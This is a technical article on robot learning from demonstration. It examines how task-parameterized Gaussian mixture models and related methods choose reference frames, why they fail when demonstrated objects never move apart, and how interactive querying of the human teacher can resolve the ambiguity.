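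Fitting a straight line would also solve this small example. It would have more trouble with a fixture that turns, because the target then depends on the sine and cosine of the angle, and a few demonstrations are not enough to learn that relation. TP-GMM has this geometry built in. The frames seem to matter more than the Gaussian mixture here, since Calinon also combined candidate frames with two other ways of encoding the demonstrations, one based on Gaussian processes, and both adapted well to the new layouts.

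In *On improving the extrapolation capability of task-parameterized movement models*, Calinon, Alizadeh and Caldwell (2013) taught a robot arm to roll out pizza dough. After five demonstrations by hand, the arm adjusted its rolling to the dough's position, orientation and elongation, which a camera measured. They report that their task-parameterized model extrapolated further than three alternatives, including Gaussian process regression.

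The tutorial compares the resulting paths in drawings, without error figures. Sena, Michael and Howard (2019), in *Improving Task-Parameterised Movement Learning Generalisation with Frame-Weighted Trajectory Generation*, report numbers that are less favourable to TP-GMM. In a simulation, they trained the model on four demonstrations of moving from one pocket to another, starting about 1.5 metres from the goal, then tested it from starting points all over a grid 10 metres across. The standard model worked only near the demonstrations. Each path should have had ten points inside a box at the start and ten inside a box at the goal, showing that it left and entered in the right direction. On average, the count was off by 19.3 points.

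They trace part of the trouble to the irrelevant frame's remaining influence. In the fixture and bin example, the bin has 2% of the weight, so it pulls the hand off target by 2% of the distance between the two predictions. That is 1.2 mm when the predictions are 60 mm apart and 12 mm when they are 600 mm apart. An error of 1.2 mm might be tolerable, but 12 mm would ruin almost any insertion.

Their remedy is to increase the difference in influence between frames. At each moment, the software calculates each frame's importance, starting from its share of the total precision of all frames. It then multiplies each frame's precision by a weight based on this importance, and tunes how strongly the weights favour the dominant frame by checking how well the model reproduces the demonstrations. If the importance itself serves as the weight, the fixture gets 0.98 and the bin 0.02, which reduces the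 bin's pull from 1.2 mm to about 0.02 mm. In the grid test, weighting lowered the average number of misplaced points from 19.3 to 1.

Those demonstrations were unusually clean, so the test with beginners is more informative. Thirty-six people without a background in robotics each taught a real arm three times to remove plants from a tray of 100 and drop them into a bucket. Weighting reduced the error by about 30% across the 108 sessions. Sena and colleagues measured the error by comparing the generated paths with the demonstrated grasps, so the figure does not show how many more plants the robot would have picked up.

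### When the objects never move apart

In all these examples, the demonstrations contained some variation for the model to use. Now suppose the worker recorded every demonstration with the bin and the fixture bolted to the same bench. The bin never moved relative to the fixture, so the hand's end position varies by 2 mm relative to both. When somebody later moves the bin, the two predictions are again 200 mm and 260 mm.

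| | Bin moved during teaching | Bin never moved |
|---|---|---|
| Spread relative to the fixture | 2 mm | 2 mm |
| Spread relative to the bin | 14 mm | 2 mm |
| The bin's share of the weight | 2% | 50% |
| Where the hand goes | 201.2 mm | 230 mm |
| Spread that the model gives for this position | 2.0 mm | 1.4 mm |
| Where the hand goes with importance as the weight | 200.02 mm | 230 mm |

The hand goes to 230 mm, halfway between the two predictions, which is equally wrong whether the worker meant the fixture or the bin. Weighting the frames by importance does not help, because frames with equal spreads get equal weights.

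The computed spread shrinks from 2 mm to 1.4 mm, which is less variation than the demonstrations show in either frame. The formula for S contains the covariance matrices of the frames but not their centres, so the result would be 1.4 mm whether the two predictions coincided or lay six metres apart. Adding the precisions also treats the frames as independent measurements, although both describe the same recordings. Bolting two more objects to the bench and adding their frames would reduce the computed spread to 1 mm without any new demonstrations.

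Pignat, Silvério and Calinon (2020), in *Learning from demonstration using products of experts*, criticize the common practice of learning a model in each frame separately and then multiplying the models. Nothing then ensures that the product matches the demonstrations. It roughly does when, for example, the data vary widely in every frame but one. Consistent with this, the table shows that the product has a spread of 2.0 mm, like the recordings, when the bin moved, but 1.4 mm when it did not, even for the layout in which the worker taught.

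The joint fit in TP-GMM does not prevent this. It ensures that all frames divide the movement into the same stretches, but the software still computes each frame's covariance matrix separately. Pignat and colleagues instead train the models so that their product matches the data. For the bolted bench, this would mean choosing a precision p for the fixture and q for the bin such that p + q = 0.25, which corrects the overconfidence by giving the right spread of 2 mm. But every way of splitting 0.25 between them fits the recordings equally well, so the recordings don't favour either object. In the new scene, the hand would go to 200 + 60 × q/0.25 mm, which could be anywhere from 200 to 260 mm depending on the split.

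A person can supply what the demonstrations leave out. Huang and colleagues let the user give each frame a confidence between 0 and 1, and multiply the frame's precision by it. With 0.9 for the fixture and 0.1 for the bin, the hand goes to 206 mm instead of 230 mm. Sena and colleagues doubt that a novice could choose such numbers.

Just before the multiplication, the software has two precise predictions 60 mm apart, which is evidence of a conflict. The product of two Gaussians is another Gaussian multiplied by a constant, and the constant is tiny when the two barely overlap. The software discards the constant because it needs only the position and spread to move the arm. A program could keep the constant as a warning, but it would give many false alarms. Even in the successful example, the 60 mm gap is more than four times what the recordings would predict, because the new layout lies outside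 the range the worker demonstrated. A useful check would need to look for frames whose predictions are both precise and far apart.

*VIDP* (2026), which builds on TP-GMM to teach robots when to be stiff and when to yield, describes the product of the frames' predictions as ensuring that a path satisfies the constraints of all frames at once. That holds only if the constraints are compatible. At 230 mm, the hand is 15 standard deviations from each frame's prediction, so it satisfies none of them.

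The false precision can also affect how the robot behaves on contact. Calinon combines TP-GMM with a controller that makes the arm stiff where the demonstrations varied little and soft elsewhere, and *VIDP* also derives stiffness from the variances. If stiffness is proportional to precision, an arm taught on the bolted bench would hold the wrong position almost twice as stiffly as the arm in the first example holds the right one.

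### Consistency as evidence of intent

TP-GMM assumes that people are consistent about what matters and less careful about the rest. This is reasonable if everything that could vary did vary during teaching. But if the bin can't move, a constant distance to it is not evidence that the distance matters.

A distance can stay constant across demonstrations without the demonstrator intending it. In the bucket experiment, the hands always finished in the same place, and the model correctly treated this as a requirement. But the table presumably never moved, so the recordings would have looked the same whether the bucket belonged at a fixed spot in front of the robot or at a fixed spot on the table.

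A teacher's habits have a similar effect. Calinon, Guenter and Billard observe that an expert teacher explores the variations a task allows, while a naive user may demonstrate it the same way several times. An expert gave the demonstrations in their experiments, so their results show that the method works with good teaching, which a factory can't count on.

The arm's limits can also reduce variation between demonstrations. Pignat and colleagues warn that separately learned models do not distinguish the task's characteristics from the robot's capabilities. If an arm can only just reach the fixture, its hand will arrive there in much the same posture every time, whether or not the posture matters.

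Variation can mislead in the other direction too. In one of Calinon's simulations, a two-armed robot has to follow one object with each hand but sometimes cannot reach both. In some demonstrations, one hand stays on its object and the other falls short. The second hand's distance from its object then varies a lot, although the demonstrator wanted it to be zero. Pignat and colleagues conclude that a robot has to distinguish between variance and priority, because a goal sacrificed for a more important one looks unimportant. Inattention produces the same kind of variation, as in the example of the coffee cup and the laptop.

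Newer methods make the same assumption. *Fast Non-Parametric Heteroscedastic Imitation Learning With Geometric Priors* (2026) describes a robot that learned to pick up a bottle from three demonstrations at different angles and to set it down from three at similar angles. The robot then let an operator choose the pick angle but firmly guided the placement angle. This is right if the teacher kept the placement angle constant on purpose, but the robot would have given the same guidance if the teacher had simply found that angle comfortable.

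The model's output gives no warning, so a person has to check the path. *Earth to Moon Bilateral Teleoperation for Lunar Assembly* (2026) uses TP-GMM to build a library of assembly skills. An operator views the planned movement in extended reality, can shift its start and goal frames, and watches a simulated run before the robot moves. On the bolted bench, such a preview would expose the mistake only if the operator tried a layout in which the bin and the fixture had moved apart, because in the layout used for teaching, the path looks correct whichever object the worker had in mind.

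## Choosing demonstrations and candidate frames

A worker can solve the bolted-bench problem by unbolting the bin and moving it between recordings. If nobody can move the objects, or nobody thinks to, the missing information has to come from elsewhere, usually an assumption a designer built into the software.

### Which objects to move, and how often

The candidate frames have to move relative to one another. Suppose the worker rolls the whole bench 100 mm to the left between recordings, with the bin and the fixture still bolted to it. The hand's position varies relative to the robot's base, so the model gives the base little weight. But the hand's distances to the bin and the fixture stay the same, so those two frames still get equal weights, even after ten recordings with the bench in ten places.

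Every pair of candidate frames therefore has to move apart or closer together at least once. One change of layout can cover several pairs. If the worker moves the bin 100 mm to the left and the fixture 40 mm to the left, both have moved relative to the base, and the distance between them has changed by 60 mm. The objects also need to turn. If the fixture moves but always faces the same way, the recordings do not show whether the hand should approach from the fixture's left or from the base's left.

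In principle, two recordings could then separate all the frames, but hand tremor makes that unreliable. Calinon taught the pizza robot with five demonstrations, and Huang and colleagues recorded eight for a pick-and-place task, but it is unclear from either number how many the robot needed. To test this, Ramírez Montero, Franzese and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Multi-Reference Frame Skills from Demonstration with Task-Parameterized Gaussian Processes*, recorded ten demonstrations of an arm putting a milk carton on a shelf, moving both the carton and its destination between recordings. They trained models on different numbers of these recordings and tried each model in ten new layouts. The robot succeeded in 5 layouts with four recordings, 7 with six, 8 with eight and all 10 with ten. Ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 75%, so a factory would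 need a longer test.

The researchers chose those layouts themselves. They warn that their method fails in new layouts if the demonstrated ones are too similar, and that a demonstrator might not know how to vary them.

### What novices do without help

In *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, Sena and Howard (2019) asked 30 people with no background in robotics to guide a small arm through a maze. The robot, which learned with TP-GMM, then had to reach the goal from 140 test points spread over a start zone of 20 by 6 cm. Sena and Howard measured teaching efficiency as the share of test points from which the robot succeeded, divided by the number of demonstrations.

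Without feedback, the median efficiency was 7.6%. Most participants gave too few demonstrations, and only seven achieved reasonably good coverage. With feedback, the median rose to 13.4% and everyone got the robot to cover nearly the whole zone. After each demonstration, these participants saw the robot's planned path from every test point, coloured green if it worked and red if it failed. Adding rules about where to demonstrate next made no significant difference.

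A real arm cannot try out every position so quickly. In the plant-picking task from the frame-weighting test, a single pick took about 25 seconds. Sena and Howard used this task in a second experiment, in which 36 workers at a plant nursery taught the arm. They divided the workers into four groups of nine and gave each group a different kind of feedback during teaching.

| What the robot did during teaching | Mean efficiency | Demonstrations that added little | Plants it still could not handle |
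|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.8% | 54 | 499 |
| Repeated the pick it had just been shown | 13.9% | 51 | 619 |
| Tried plants that the worker chose | 15.3% | 39 | 485 |
| Tried the four corners and the centre | 23.5% | 6 | 827 |

Repeating the last pick helped workers notice slips, such as demonstrating on the wrong plant, but it gave them no information about other positions. Workers who could choose the tests did little better, so novices seem to need help with testing as well as teaching. The five fixed tests nearly eliminated demonstrations that added little, most of which were too close to an earlier one.

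Each group taught 27 sessions with 100 plants each, or 2,700 plants in total. As the last column shows, the robot could not handle about 31% of them after teaching with the five fixed tests, compared with 18% after teaching without feedback. Sena and Howard suggest that the workers who had the tests either stopped too early or ran out of time. Five picks take about two minutes, so a 15-minute session has room for at most seven demonstrations. The tests made each demonstration more useful but left time for fewer. Simulating the test picks on a screen, as in the maze, would save most of that time.

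Workers might also become better teachers in general and need less help with each new job. In *Investigating the Impact of Experience on a User's Ability*, Moorman, Gopalan and colleagues had 28 people teach an arm to pack a box, set a table, mix soil and dispense medicine. Participants split each job into steps, demonstrated each step three times by hand and combined the steps into programs. Their demonstrations were sufficient if the steps could also handle variations of the job, such as a different number of place settings, and necessary if no step duplicated what other steps could already do. After each job, participants watched a video of the best way to teach it.

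Over the four jobs, participants chose more reusable steps, recorded fewer redundant ones and finished faster, even though every job was new to them. Experience teaching people did not significantly predict either score. The study had no group that practised without the videos, so the improvement could have come from practice, the expert's advice or both. Participants never saw the robot carry out what they had taught it.

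The scores measured how people divided up a job, so moving the objects between recordings would not have changed the scores. Workers could plausibly learn to vary the layout in the same way, but the study did not test this. *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (Zhu, Sun and Howard, 2024) proposes training novices with machine teaching, which uses algorithms to find the examples that would teach a learner most efficiently.

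### Steady hands and varied scenes

The advice to vary demonstrations seems to conflict with evidence that robots learn better from consistent ones. In *Consistency Matters*, Sakr, Van der Loos and colleagues (2024) asked 24 people to guide a robot arm around a box to press nine buttons, and 30 others to guide an arm carrying a bottle under an obstacle without spilling. They took up to ten measures of each demonstration, including path length, joint effort and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). An algorithm then divided the sets of demonstrations into a consistent group, in which these measures varied little, and an inconsistent group.

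With TP-GMM as the learner, consistent sets of button demonstrations led to 76% success at the demonstrated positions and 63% at 49 new ones, compared with 24% and 22% for inconsistent sets. For the bottle, consistent sets scored 79% at the demonstrated positions and 81% at new ones, compared with 25% and 49% for inconsistent sets. The bottle result is partly circular, because half of the success score depended on carrying the bottle smoothly and upright, and jerk was one of the measures used to sort the demonstrations. The button task had no such overlap.

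Sakr and colleagues kept the number of demonstrations and the positions of the targets the same for everyone. The groups therefore differed in how people handled the arm, while the scenes varied equally in both. The two kinds of variation have opposite effects on TP-GMM. Suppose the hand stops at the fixture with a standard deviation of σ, and the bin's position relative to the fixture varies between recordings with a standard deviation of s. The hand's spread relative to the bin is then √(σ² + s²), and the formulas for combining frames give the bin this share of the weight:

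1 / (2 + s²/σ²)

| Bin's share of the weight | Bin never moves | s = 14 mm | s = 50 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady hand (σ = 2 mm) | 50% | 2.0% | 0.16% |
| Unsteady hand (σ = 10 mm) | 50% | 25% | 3.7% |

Steadying the hand or moving the bin further reduces the bin's unwanted influence, because only the ratio of s to σ matters. If the bin never moves, steadiness makes no difference. Moving the bin further also helps when the robot later works outside the demonstrated range. With a steady hand and predictions 600 mm apart, raising s from 14 to 50 mm reduces the error from the earlier 12 mm to about 1 mm.

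Consistency scores are therefore fair only for comparing recordings of the same set of layouts. Path length varies least when nothing in the scene moves, so a factory that kept only the most consistent recordings from a mixed collection might discard the ones that distinguish the frames. It is safer to choose the layouts first and then ask the worker to repeat any clumsy recording. Practice also helps. In the button experiment, success at the demonstrated positions rose from 52% after the first trial to 85% after the sixth, with most of the improvement in the second session, on a later day.

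### Choosing frames by their effect on a goal

When the recordings already exist and nobody can go back to vary the scene, an engineer can try to improve the choice of frames instead. Besides the confidence weights, which a person has to set, Huang and colleagues describe a way to select frames automatically.

The selection requires a cost function, a formula that scores how badly a movement performs the task. The software first generates movements from each candidate frame alone, adjusting the frame by trial and error to lower the cost. It keeps the best frame, pairs it with each of the others, keeps the best pair, and continues adding frames up to a chosen number. Choosing three frames out of 20 this way takes 57 searches, while testing every trio would take 1,140. This method can miss frames that are useful only in combination.

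Huang and colleagues tested this in simulation with the eight pick-and-place demonstrations. They placed the five candidate frames at the hand's positions after 2, 4, 7, 9.5 and 10 seconds. The search chose the 4-second frame first and then added the 10-second frame. These two frames match the moments when the hand grasps and releases the object.

This is a sensible choice, but the designer had already specified in the cost function where the hand should be at 4 and at 10 seconds. The search found frames that suited this goal and did not have to infer it from the demonstrations. Huang and colleagues argue that people usually understand a task's goals better than its frames. That is a good reason to use the method when an engineer can write the goal as a formula, but the method does not help a worker who can only demonstrate the job. The experiment also compared the candidate frames only with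 one another, not with a person's choice.

### Learning how much each frame matters

*Learning from Few Demonstrations with Frame-Weighted Motion Generation* (Sun, 2022) calculates the weights from the demonstrations and needs only two. Suppose the software measures everything from the bin. In the second recording, the fixture is 100 mm further from the bin than in the first, and at some stage of the movement the hand is 30 mm further from it. The fixture's weight at that stage is 30/100 = 0.3, and the bin gets the remaining 0.7. The fixture's weight should be close to 0 near the bin and close to 1 at the fixture. The software looks for a smooth curve of weights that turns one recording into the other as accurately as possible, and it treats rotations of the fixture in the same way.

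Sun trained the method on two demonstrations and tested it in four other layouts. Its error, measured as the distance from a person's demonstrated path, was 11% of TP-GMM's when a robot moved a flower from one vase to another, 13% when the robot moved a paper roll between two holders, and 23% in a simulated task. TP-GMM was a weak baseline because two demonstrations are hardly enough to estimate the variances it needs. With more demonstrations, TP-GMM improved while the error of Sun's method stayed about the same.

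The method can use so little data because it assumes that only two known frames matter at any stage and that their weights add up to one. If a task involves more frames, a person or another program must divide it into segments with two frames each. Sun also notes that the demonstrations must be high quality. The assumptions do not help with the bolted bench, because the fixture never moves relative to the bin. The calculation therefore multiplies the weight by zero, and every weight fits the demonstrations.

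Task-parameterized Gaussian processes, the method that Ramírez Montero and colleagues used for the milk carton, learn the weights from how well each frame predicts the movement. Besides making predictions, a Gaussian process estimates how uncertain each one is. The training has two stages:

1. For each frame, the software learns to predict the hand's next movement from its position in that frame and how much of the task is complete.
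2. It then applies these predictions to a separate batch of demonstrations. Another Gaussian process learns weights for each stage of the task, so that the weighted sum of the predictions matches what the hand actually did.

The weights add up to one, and the training favours frames whose predictions are both confident and correct. In a test with three frames, the weight shifted from one frame to the next in the right order. The software also steers the arm back towards positions where its predictions are more certain. Without this correction, success with the milk carton fell from 50% to 10% with four demonstrations and from 100% to 80% with ten.

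The researchers compared the method with TP-GMM by the Fréchet distance, roughly the largest gap between two paths. In 100 simulated layouts with three goals, the average distance from an expert's path was 5.6 units for the new method and 12.4 for TP-GMM, in a drawing area about 80 units wide. On the real robot, with the milk carton, the distances were 9.7 cm and 12.4 cm. The researchers conclude that their method also came closer to the goals in both settings, but their figures for the real robot show the reverse. In test layouts, TP-GMM missed the carton by 4.4 cm and the shelf position by 1.0 cm on average, compared with 4.7 cm and 1.3 cm for the new method. Following the expert's path more closely still matters if there are obstacles to avoid.

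The separate batch of demonstrations protects against choosing a frame that looks consistent only by chance. It can't distinguish between two frames that never move relative to each other, because both predict the new recordings equally well.

### Inferring a frame from one demonstration

A single recording contains no variation between demonstrations, so it fits every candidate frame perfectly. Ding, Wang and Fitzgerald (2025), in *TReF-6*, use the shape of the path instead. They assume that one dominant constraint, such as a hinge, a shelf or a socket, shapes the movement, and they look for a point towards which the hand accelerates. The software scores each possible point p by

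S(p) = −(1/T) Σ ‖ (p − xₜ)/‖p − xₜ‖ − aₜ ‖

where xₜ and aₜ are the hand's position and acceleration at time t, and T is the number of time steps. (The full formula adds a small constant to prevent division by zero.) The fraction is an arrow of length 1 from the hand to p, and the score is highest where these arrows best match the accelerations. A hand that swings a cabinet door open at a steady speed accelerates towards the hinge, so the best point should lie near the hinge.

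To find the corresponding point in a new scene, the system first identifies the feature at that point in the original scene. It sends GPT-4o, an AI model that interprets images and text, a picture of the original scene with the path drawn in, and then one with the point marked. GPT-4o names the feature, such as a hinge, and a second model marks it in the image. The system derives the frame's axes from the surface at the point and the direction from there to where the robot first makes contact. In a new scene, it looks for the same feature and adapts the movement to the new frame.

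Ding and colleagues gave a robot one demonstration each of dropping an object onto a rod, opening a cabinet door and wiping a whiteboard. They compared TReF-6, which uses an inferred frame, with a baseline that used the same movement model without that frame. To compensate for the missing frame, they gave the baseline extra help, such as the exact position of the door handle. TReF-6 succeeded in 66.7% of trials with the door in changed positions and orientations, while the baseline could not adapt to a new hinge or orientation. TReF-6 also succeeded in 66.7% of wiping trials on tilted boards. In the wiping trials where the robot had grasped the brush, it succeeded 85.7% of the time, about 52 percentage points more than the baseline.

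Many failures came from perception. The system mistook red or blue rods for a purple one, and the depth camera gave poor measurements when the door was almost edge-on. Some door handles were also too close to the table for the arm to reach. The method does not plan how to grasp an object, and it treats the tool as a single point.

In a simulated space 10 units wide, the average error in locating the hidden point rose from 0.03 units without noise to 0.58 units with 80% noise. This shows that the search tolerates noise, but the simulation was designed to satisfy the assumption that the hand is attracted to a single point.

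The assumption is less safe on other paths. If a hand moves in a straight line at constant speed, its acceleration is zero and every point gets the same score of −1. Curved paths can have several explanations. Ding and colleagues mention that obstacles, mechanical limits and a person's comfort can shape a demonstration. A worker who carries a part to a fixture in an arc may be avoiding a post, or may just be swinging their forearm around the elbow. If the path and the picture are the same, the software cannot tell these cases apart.

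Methods from 2026 rely on other assumptions. *RE4* (2026) describes a demonstration's actions relative to the object being manipulated, so the robot can reuse the demonstration when the object is elsewhere. This suits picking up a part, but not parking the arm at a fixed spot out of a colleague's way. In the bottle experiment in *Fast Non-Parametric Heteroscedastic Imitation Learning With Geometric Priors*, the designers centred the coordinates on the bottle because it looks the same from every side. *SparTa* (Röfer, Heppert and Valada, 2026) returns to variation between recordings, pooling a handful of demonstrations to find a minimal set of relationships between objects that the task requires.

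One demonstration can be enough when physical constraints in the scene determine the movement. A cabinet door can only swing around its hinge, so the path is good evidence of where the hinge is, whoever opens the door. When a worker moves a part through open space, the path also reflects that person's habits. In that case, a second recording with only the fixture moved is an easy way to check the choice of frame. If the point inferred from the path moves with the fixture, the fixture is probably the right frame. If the point stays near the worker's elbow, the fixture is the wrong frame.

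## Asking the teacher

When the recordings fit several frames, the robot can ask the person who made them. Friedrich, Münch and colleagues (1996), in *Robot Programming by Demonstration (RPD)*, proposed using human interaction to help the robot generalize. Their system built programs from single demonstrations and from intentions it acquired from the user, as Kaiser, Klingspor and Friedrich describe in *Human-Agent Interaction and Machine Learning*. According to Billard, Calinon and colleagues (2008), in *Robot Programming by Demonstration*, early systems commonly asked the teacher when a new scene made the learned task ambiguous. As machine learning improved, researchers turned to statistics over several demonstrations instead.

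If two frames never move relative to each other during teaching, statistics cannot show which one the motion depends on. A teacher can often tell in a second, but the software must first detect the ambiguity.

### Asking when the frames disagree

Franzese and colleagues call their method LIRA, for Learning Interactively to Resolve Ambiguity. It divides a demonstration into short movements, each of which ends at a goal, and looks for the frame in which each goal should stay fixed. In a new scene, the software goes through these steps for every movement:

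1. Rank the candidate frames by how much the goal varied relative to each of them, and keep those with the lowest variance. After a single demonstration there is no variance to compare, so every frame stays.
2. Use priors, assumptions built in beforehand, to favour some frames and remove others.
3. Calculate where each remaining frame puts the goal in the present scene, and group the frames whose goals coincide within a tolerance.
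4. Move the arm to the goal of the largest group and wait for the person's reaction.
5. If the goal is right, delete all frames outside the group. If it is wrong, delete the group and try another.

Suppose a worker shows a robot arm once how to pick up a cup that stands on a coaster. If the cup and coaster are later apart, the arm could move to either one and still match the demonstration. LIRA resolves this without asking the worker. After the gripper closed, its distance to the cup stayed constant, so the software infers that the gripper was carrying the cup and that the movement before the grasp was aimed at it. For the next movement, which carries the cup somewhere, the software rules out the cup as a reference frame, because a goal measured from the cup would already be met at the start.

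This prior doesn't determine where to put things down. In another test, the arm learned to place a black box on a stack of an orange box and a green box. While the stack stayed together, the arm could place the black box wherever the stack stood on the table, because both boxes' frames led to the same spot. Once somebody separated the two boxes, there were two possible goals. The arm moved to one and stopped, the person pushed it towards the other, and the robot inferred that the black box's position depends on the green box.

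On the bolted bench, TP-GMM sent the hand to 230 mm, halfway between the position predicted from the fixture and the one predicted from the bin. LIRA would go to one of those two positions, 200 or 260 mm, and wait, so even a wrong guess would be a position someone could have intended.

The person can react in three ways, depending on how the designer sets up the system. Answering "wrong" on a screen removes only the group the robot has just tried. A push also removes the goals that lie in the opposite direction. Guiding the gripper close to the right goal removes every group but the nearest. With five goals in different places, the robot may need four "wrong" answers to find the right one, but only one guided movement. Franzese and colleagues expect guiding to be the most tiring of the three.

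Trying the largest group first is a good bet if every frame is equally likely to be the right one. Whether they are equally likely depends on how the designer places them. A fixture with four markers would count four times and a bin with one marker only once, though a worker would see two objects.

Some goals depend on two objects, such as a place midway between them, so Franzese and colleagues add a candidate for every pair of frames. In their example, the robot had learned to put a cucumber in the middle of a small box, with one frame on each side. Given a larger box, it tried the right-hand frame, then the left-hand one, and found the middle after the teacher had answered "wrong" twice. With ten frames, the 45 possible pairs increase the number of candidates from 10 to 55, which makes the search longer.

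### One demonstration and a few pushes

Franzese and colleagues tested LIRA with 12 engineering students who had never guided a robot arm by hand. The task was to stack six numbered boxes in pairs: 1 on 2, 3 on 4 and 5 on 6. Each placement had five candidate frames, one for every box except the one in the gripper.

The students also taught a version of the system that chose at random between equally consistent frames. Whenever it failed, they had to demonstrate the whole task again in the new arrangement, for a total of four demonstrations of about two minutes each. With LIRA, they gave one full demonstration, then corrected the robot in three more arrangements with pushes lasting about one second each. LIRA cut teaching time by at least half, and on average the students rated it better on all six questions of a standard workload questionnaire.

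Going from four demonstrations to one cuts the time spent demonstrating by three quarters. Total time probably fell by less because the robot's own runs take time with either system.

LIRA never stacked a box wrongly, but a student stood beside the arm to correct it each time it paused, and the students knew exactly which box belonged on which. The study shows that correcting the arm with a push takes much less effort than giving a new demonstration. It does not compare LIRA with a menu from which the worker picks the frame, as in ordinary waypoint programming. A menu might have worked just as well for six clearly numbered boxes.

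### When silence counts as approval

In the study, the robot paused at each doubtful goal. If nobody pushed it within a time limit, the software recorded the goal as correct and deleted all the frames outside that group. The teacher therefore has to act only when something is wrong, but the software would also record a wrong goal as correct if the teacher missed the pause while answering a colleague.

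How much the silence proves depends on how closely the worker is watching. If the robot's guess has a probability p of being right, and the worker overlooks a wrong guess with probability m, the probability that the guess is right after a silence is

p / (p + (1 − p)m)

With two equally likely goals, the robot's guess has a 50% chance of being right. If the worker misses one wrong guess in 20, silence raises that chance to 95%. If the worker misses half of them, it rises to 67%, and if nobody is there, it stays at 50%. The software treats the guess as certain in all three cases.

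The mistake also persists, because the published algorithm never restores a deleted frame to the list. If only the wrong frame is left, the robot will place the next part wrongly without pausing. Eiband's skill recognition also accepts any label the worker does not correct, but the worker can read that label on a screen.

The software treats any push as a correction, so a passer-by who brushes against the arm could make it delete the correct frame.

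A designer could require the worker to press a button to approve a goal, and leave the question open if nobody does. This would add a second or so per question. That short delay seems worth accepting to know that somebody looked, at least in the stacking task, where every placement was settled after three new arrangements.

### Questions that wait for a later scene

LIRA does not try to distinguish frames whose goals coincide. If the worker approves the black box's position while the orange and green boxes are still stacked, the frames for both stacked boxes stay on the list. The robot asks by moving to a position, so the worker's answer can't distinguish frames that give the same position. If two objects never move apart, the robot never asks which one matters.

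However, the robot may ask its question at a bad time. A fixture and a bin may stay bolted together for months until a maintenance crew moves the bin one evening. The robot then stops and asks a night-shift worker who did not teach the task and may never have seen it done by hand.

The teacher can make the question come up sooner by rearranging the objects right after the demonstration, as in effect happened in the stacking study. The remedy is the same as moving objects between recordings, but each new layout takes a push instead of a full demonstration.

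The tolerance for grouping goals also has to be chosen carefully. If it is 10 mm and the bin has shifted 6 mm relative to the fixture, the software treats the two goals as one and does not ask the teacher, so the part may land 6 mm off. With a tolerance smaller than the camera's error, the robot would ask about differences that do not exist.

### Features the teacher neglected

LIRA discards high-variance frames before it queries the teacher. That would be a mistake in the coffee-cup example, where the distance from the laptop varied but still mattered. Merker and colleagues propose Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, which treats such variation as a reason to query the teacher.

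The method describes a movement by features, such as the cup's tilt or its distance from the laptop. For each feature i, θᵢ stands for how much the person cares about it and βᵢ for how much attention it received during the demonstrations. The probability that the person demonstrates a movement τ is proportional to

exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + … + βₖθₖφₖ(τ))

where φᵢ(τ) is the value of feature i added up over the movement and k is the number of features. Care and attention appear only as a product, so the demonstrations cannot show which of the two was missing.

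The software first computes the variance of each feature across the demonstrations. Whether a variance is high depends on the feature, so the researchers simulate demonstrators who pursue each feature and others who ignore it, and record the variances each group produces. The software then considers every possible set of neglected features (16 sets for four features) and picks the one that best explains the observed variances. If all sets are equally likely beforehand, this amounts to flagging each feature whose variance looks more like that of the simulated demonstrators who ignored it, because the software treats the features as independent.

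On its own, the variance test would flag features the teacher did not attend to, including ones nobody cares about, such as the cup's distance from a fork. A language model (GPT-5.2 in the experiments) therefore first removes features that a typical person would not consider necessary for the task, so the robot doesn't ask about them. This works for everyday objects such as coffee and laptops. In a factory, however, a typical person may not know that a coated lens must stay away from a certain air vent. If the model removes the lens's distance from the vent, the robot will never ask about it.

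The robot then tells the teacher which features were flagged, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them. When it combines the two batches, it uses the new demonstrations to learn about those features and the original ones to learn about the rest.

In simulation, a robot arm received ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then up to five targeted ones. For each feature neglected on its own, the method learned the demonstrator's preferences better than asking about randomly chosen features did. It also did better when two features were neglected, but by an amount that varied from pair to pair. There was less to gain when the demonstrator had neglected the cup's height above the table, because movements that did well on the other three features tended to do well on height too.

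Merker and colleagues then had 12 people guide a real arm carrying a mug. Everyone knew the four aims: keep the mug upright, stay low, and stay away from the laptop and from people. The robot requested demonstrations in three ways, and each person tried all three. The score measures how good the movements the robot chose were, on a scale where the worst and best test movements are 1 point apart.

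| What the robot did before the demonstrations | Change in score | Workload | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only asked for them | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 people |
| Carried out the movement as it had learned it so far | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 people |
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 people |

Naming the feature was the only approach that improved the score, by about 2% of the range. The differences in workload were not significant. The researchers supplied the correct feature, so the experiment tested the request but not whether the robot could detect a neglected feature.

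Much of the improvement came from how the software used the new demonstrations. When the researchers weighted all demonstrations equally, naming the feature changed the score by −0.017, no better than the other two conditions. When they applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. A question therefore helps partly because the software can use it to identify what the answer is about.

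When the robot named the feature, most people reported that they had emphasized it, whereas those who had watched the robot's movement often misjudged which feature was the problem. But people interpreted the request differently, with some showing the robot a comfortable working distance from the named object and others keeping as far away as they could. When the robot asked about distance from a person, participants' average values had a standard deviation of 0.099, compared with 0.022 when it gave no guidance. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour.

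The method also misses a problem that LIRA catches. It treats low variance as a sign of care, so on the bolted bench it would infer that the worker had taught the distance to the bin very carefully. LIRA would detect the problem as soon as the bin moved, but it could discard the laptop before asking the teacher, so a robot that might face both problems needs both checks.

### Showing the interpretation for the user to edit

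A robot can also display its whole interpretation and let the user find the errors, so the software doesn't have to detect when its interpretation is uncertain. Alexandrova, Cakmak and colleagues built such a system for a two-armed robot in *Robot Programming by Demonstration with Interactive Action Visualizations* (2014). The user demonstrates a task once by moving the arms to a series of positions and saving each by voice command. The software assigns each position to the nearest object, or to the robot's base if no object is close. A screen shows the saved positions as small grippers, with arrows to the objects they depend on, and the user can right-click a gripper to choose another object.

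One of the researchers programmed 12 household tasks in this way, including stacking cups and screwing a lid onto a bottle. The robot succeeded in 50 of 60 trials with the objects in new places, and all the failures came from errors in locating them.

Ten novices then programmed three of the tasks, taking 31 minutes on average, compared with about nine for an expert. All ten got the robot to do the tasks in the layouts they worked with. In new layouts, their programs succeeded in 71% of trials, compared with 87% for the expert's. The most common cause of poor generalization was a wrong reference frame. For example, two people taught the robot to pick up a plate and put it in a fixed place, but their programs defined that place relative to the plate's starting position.

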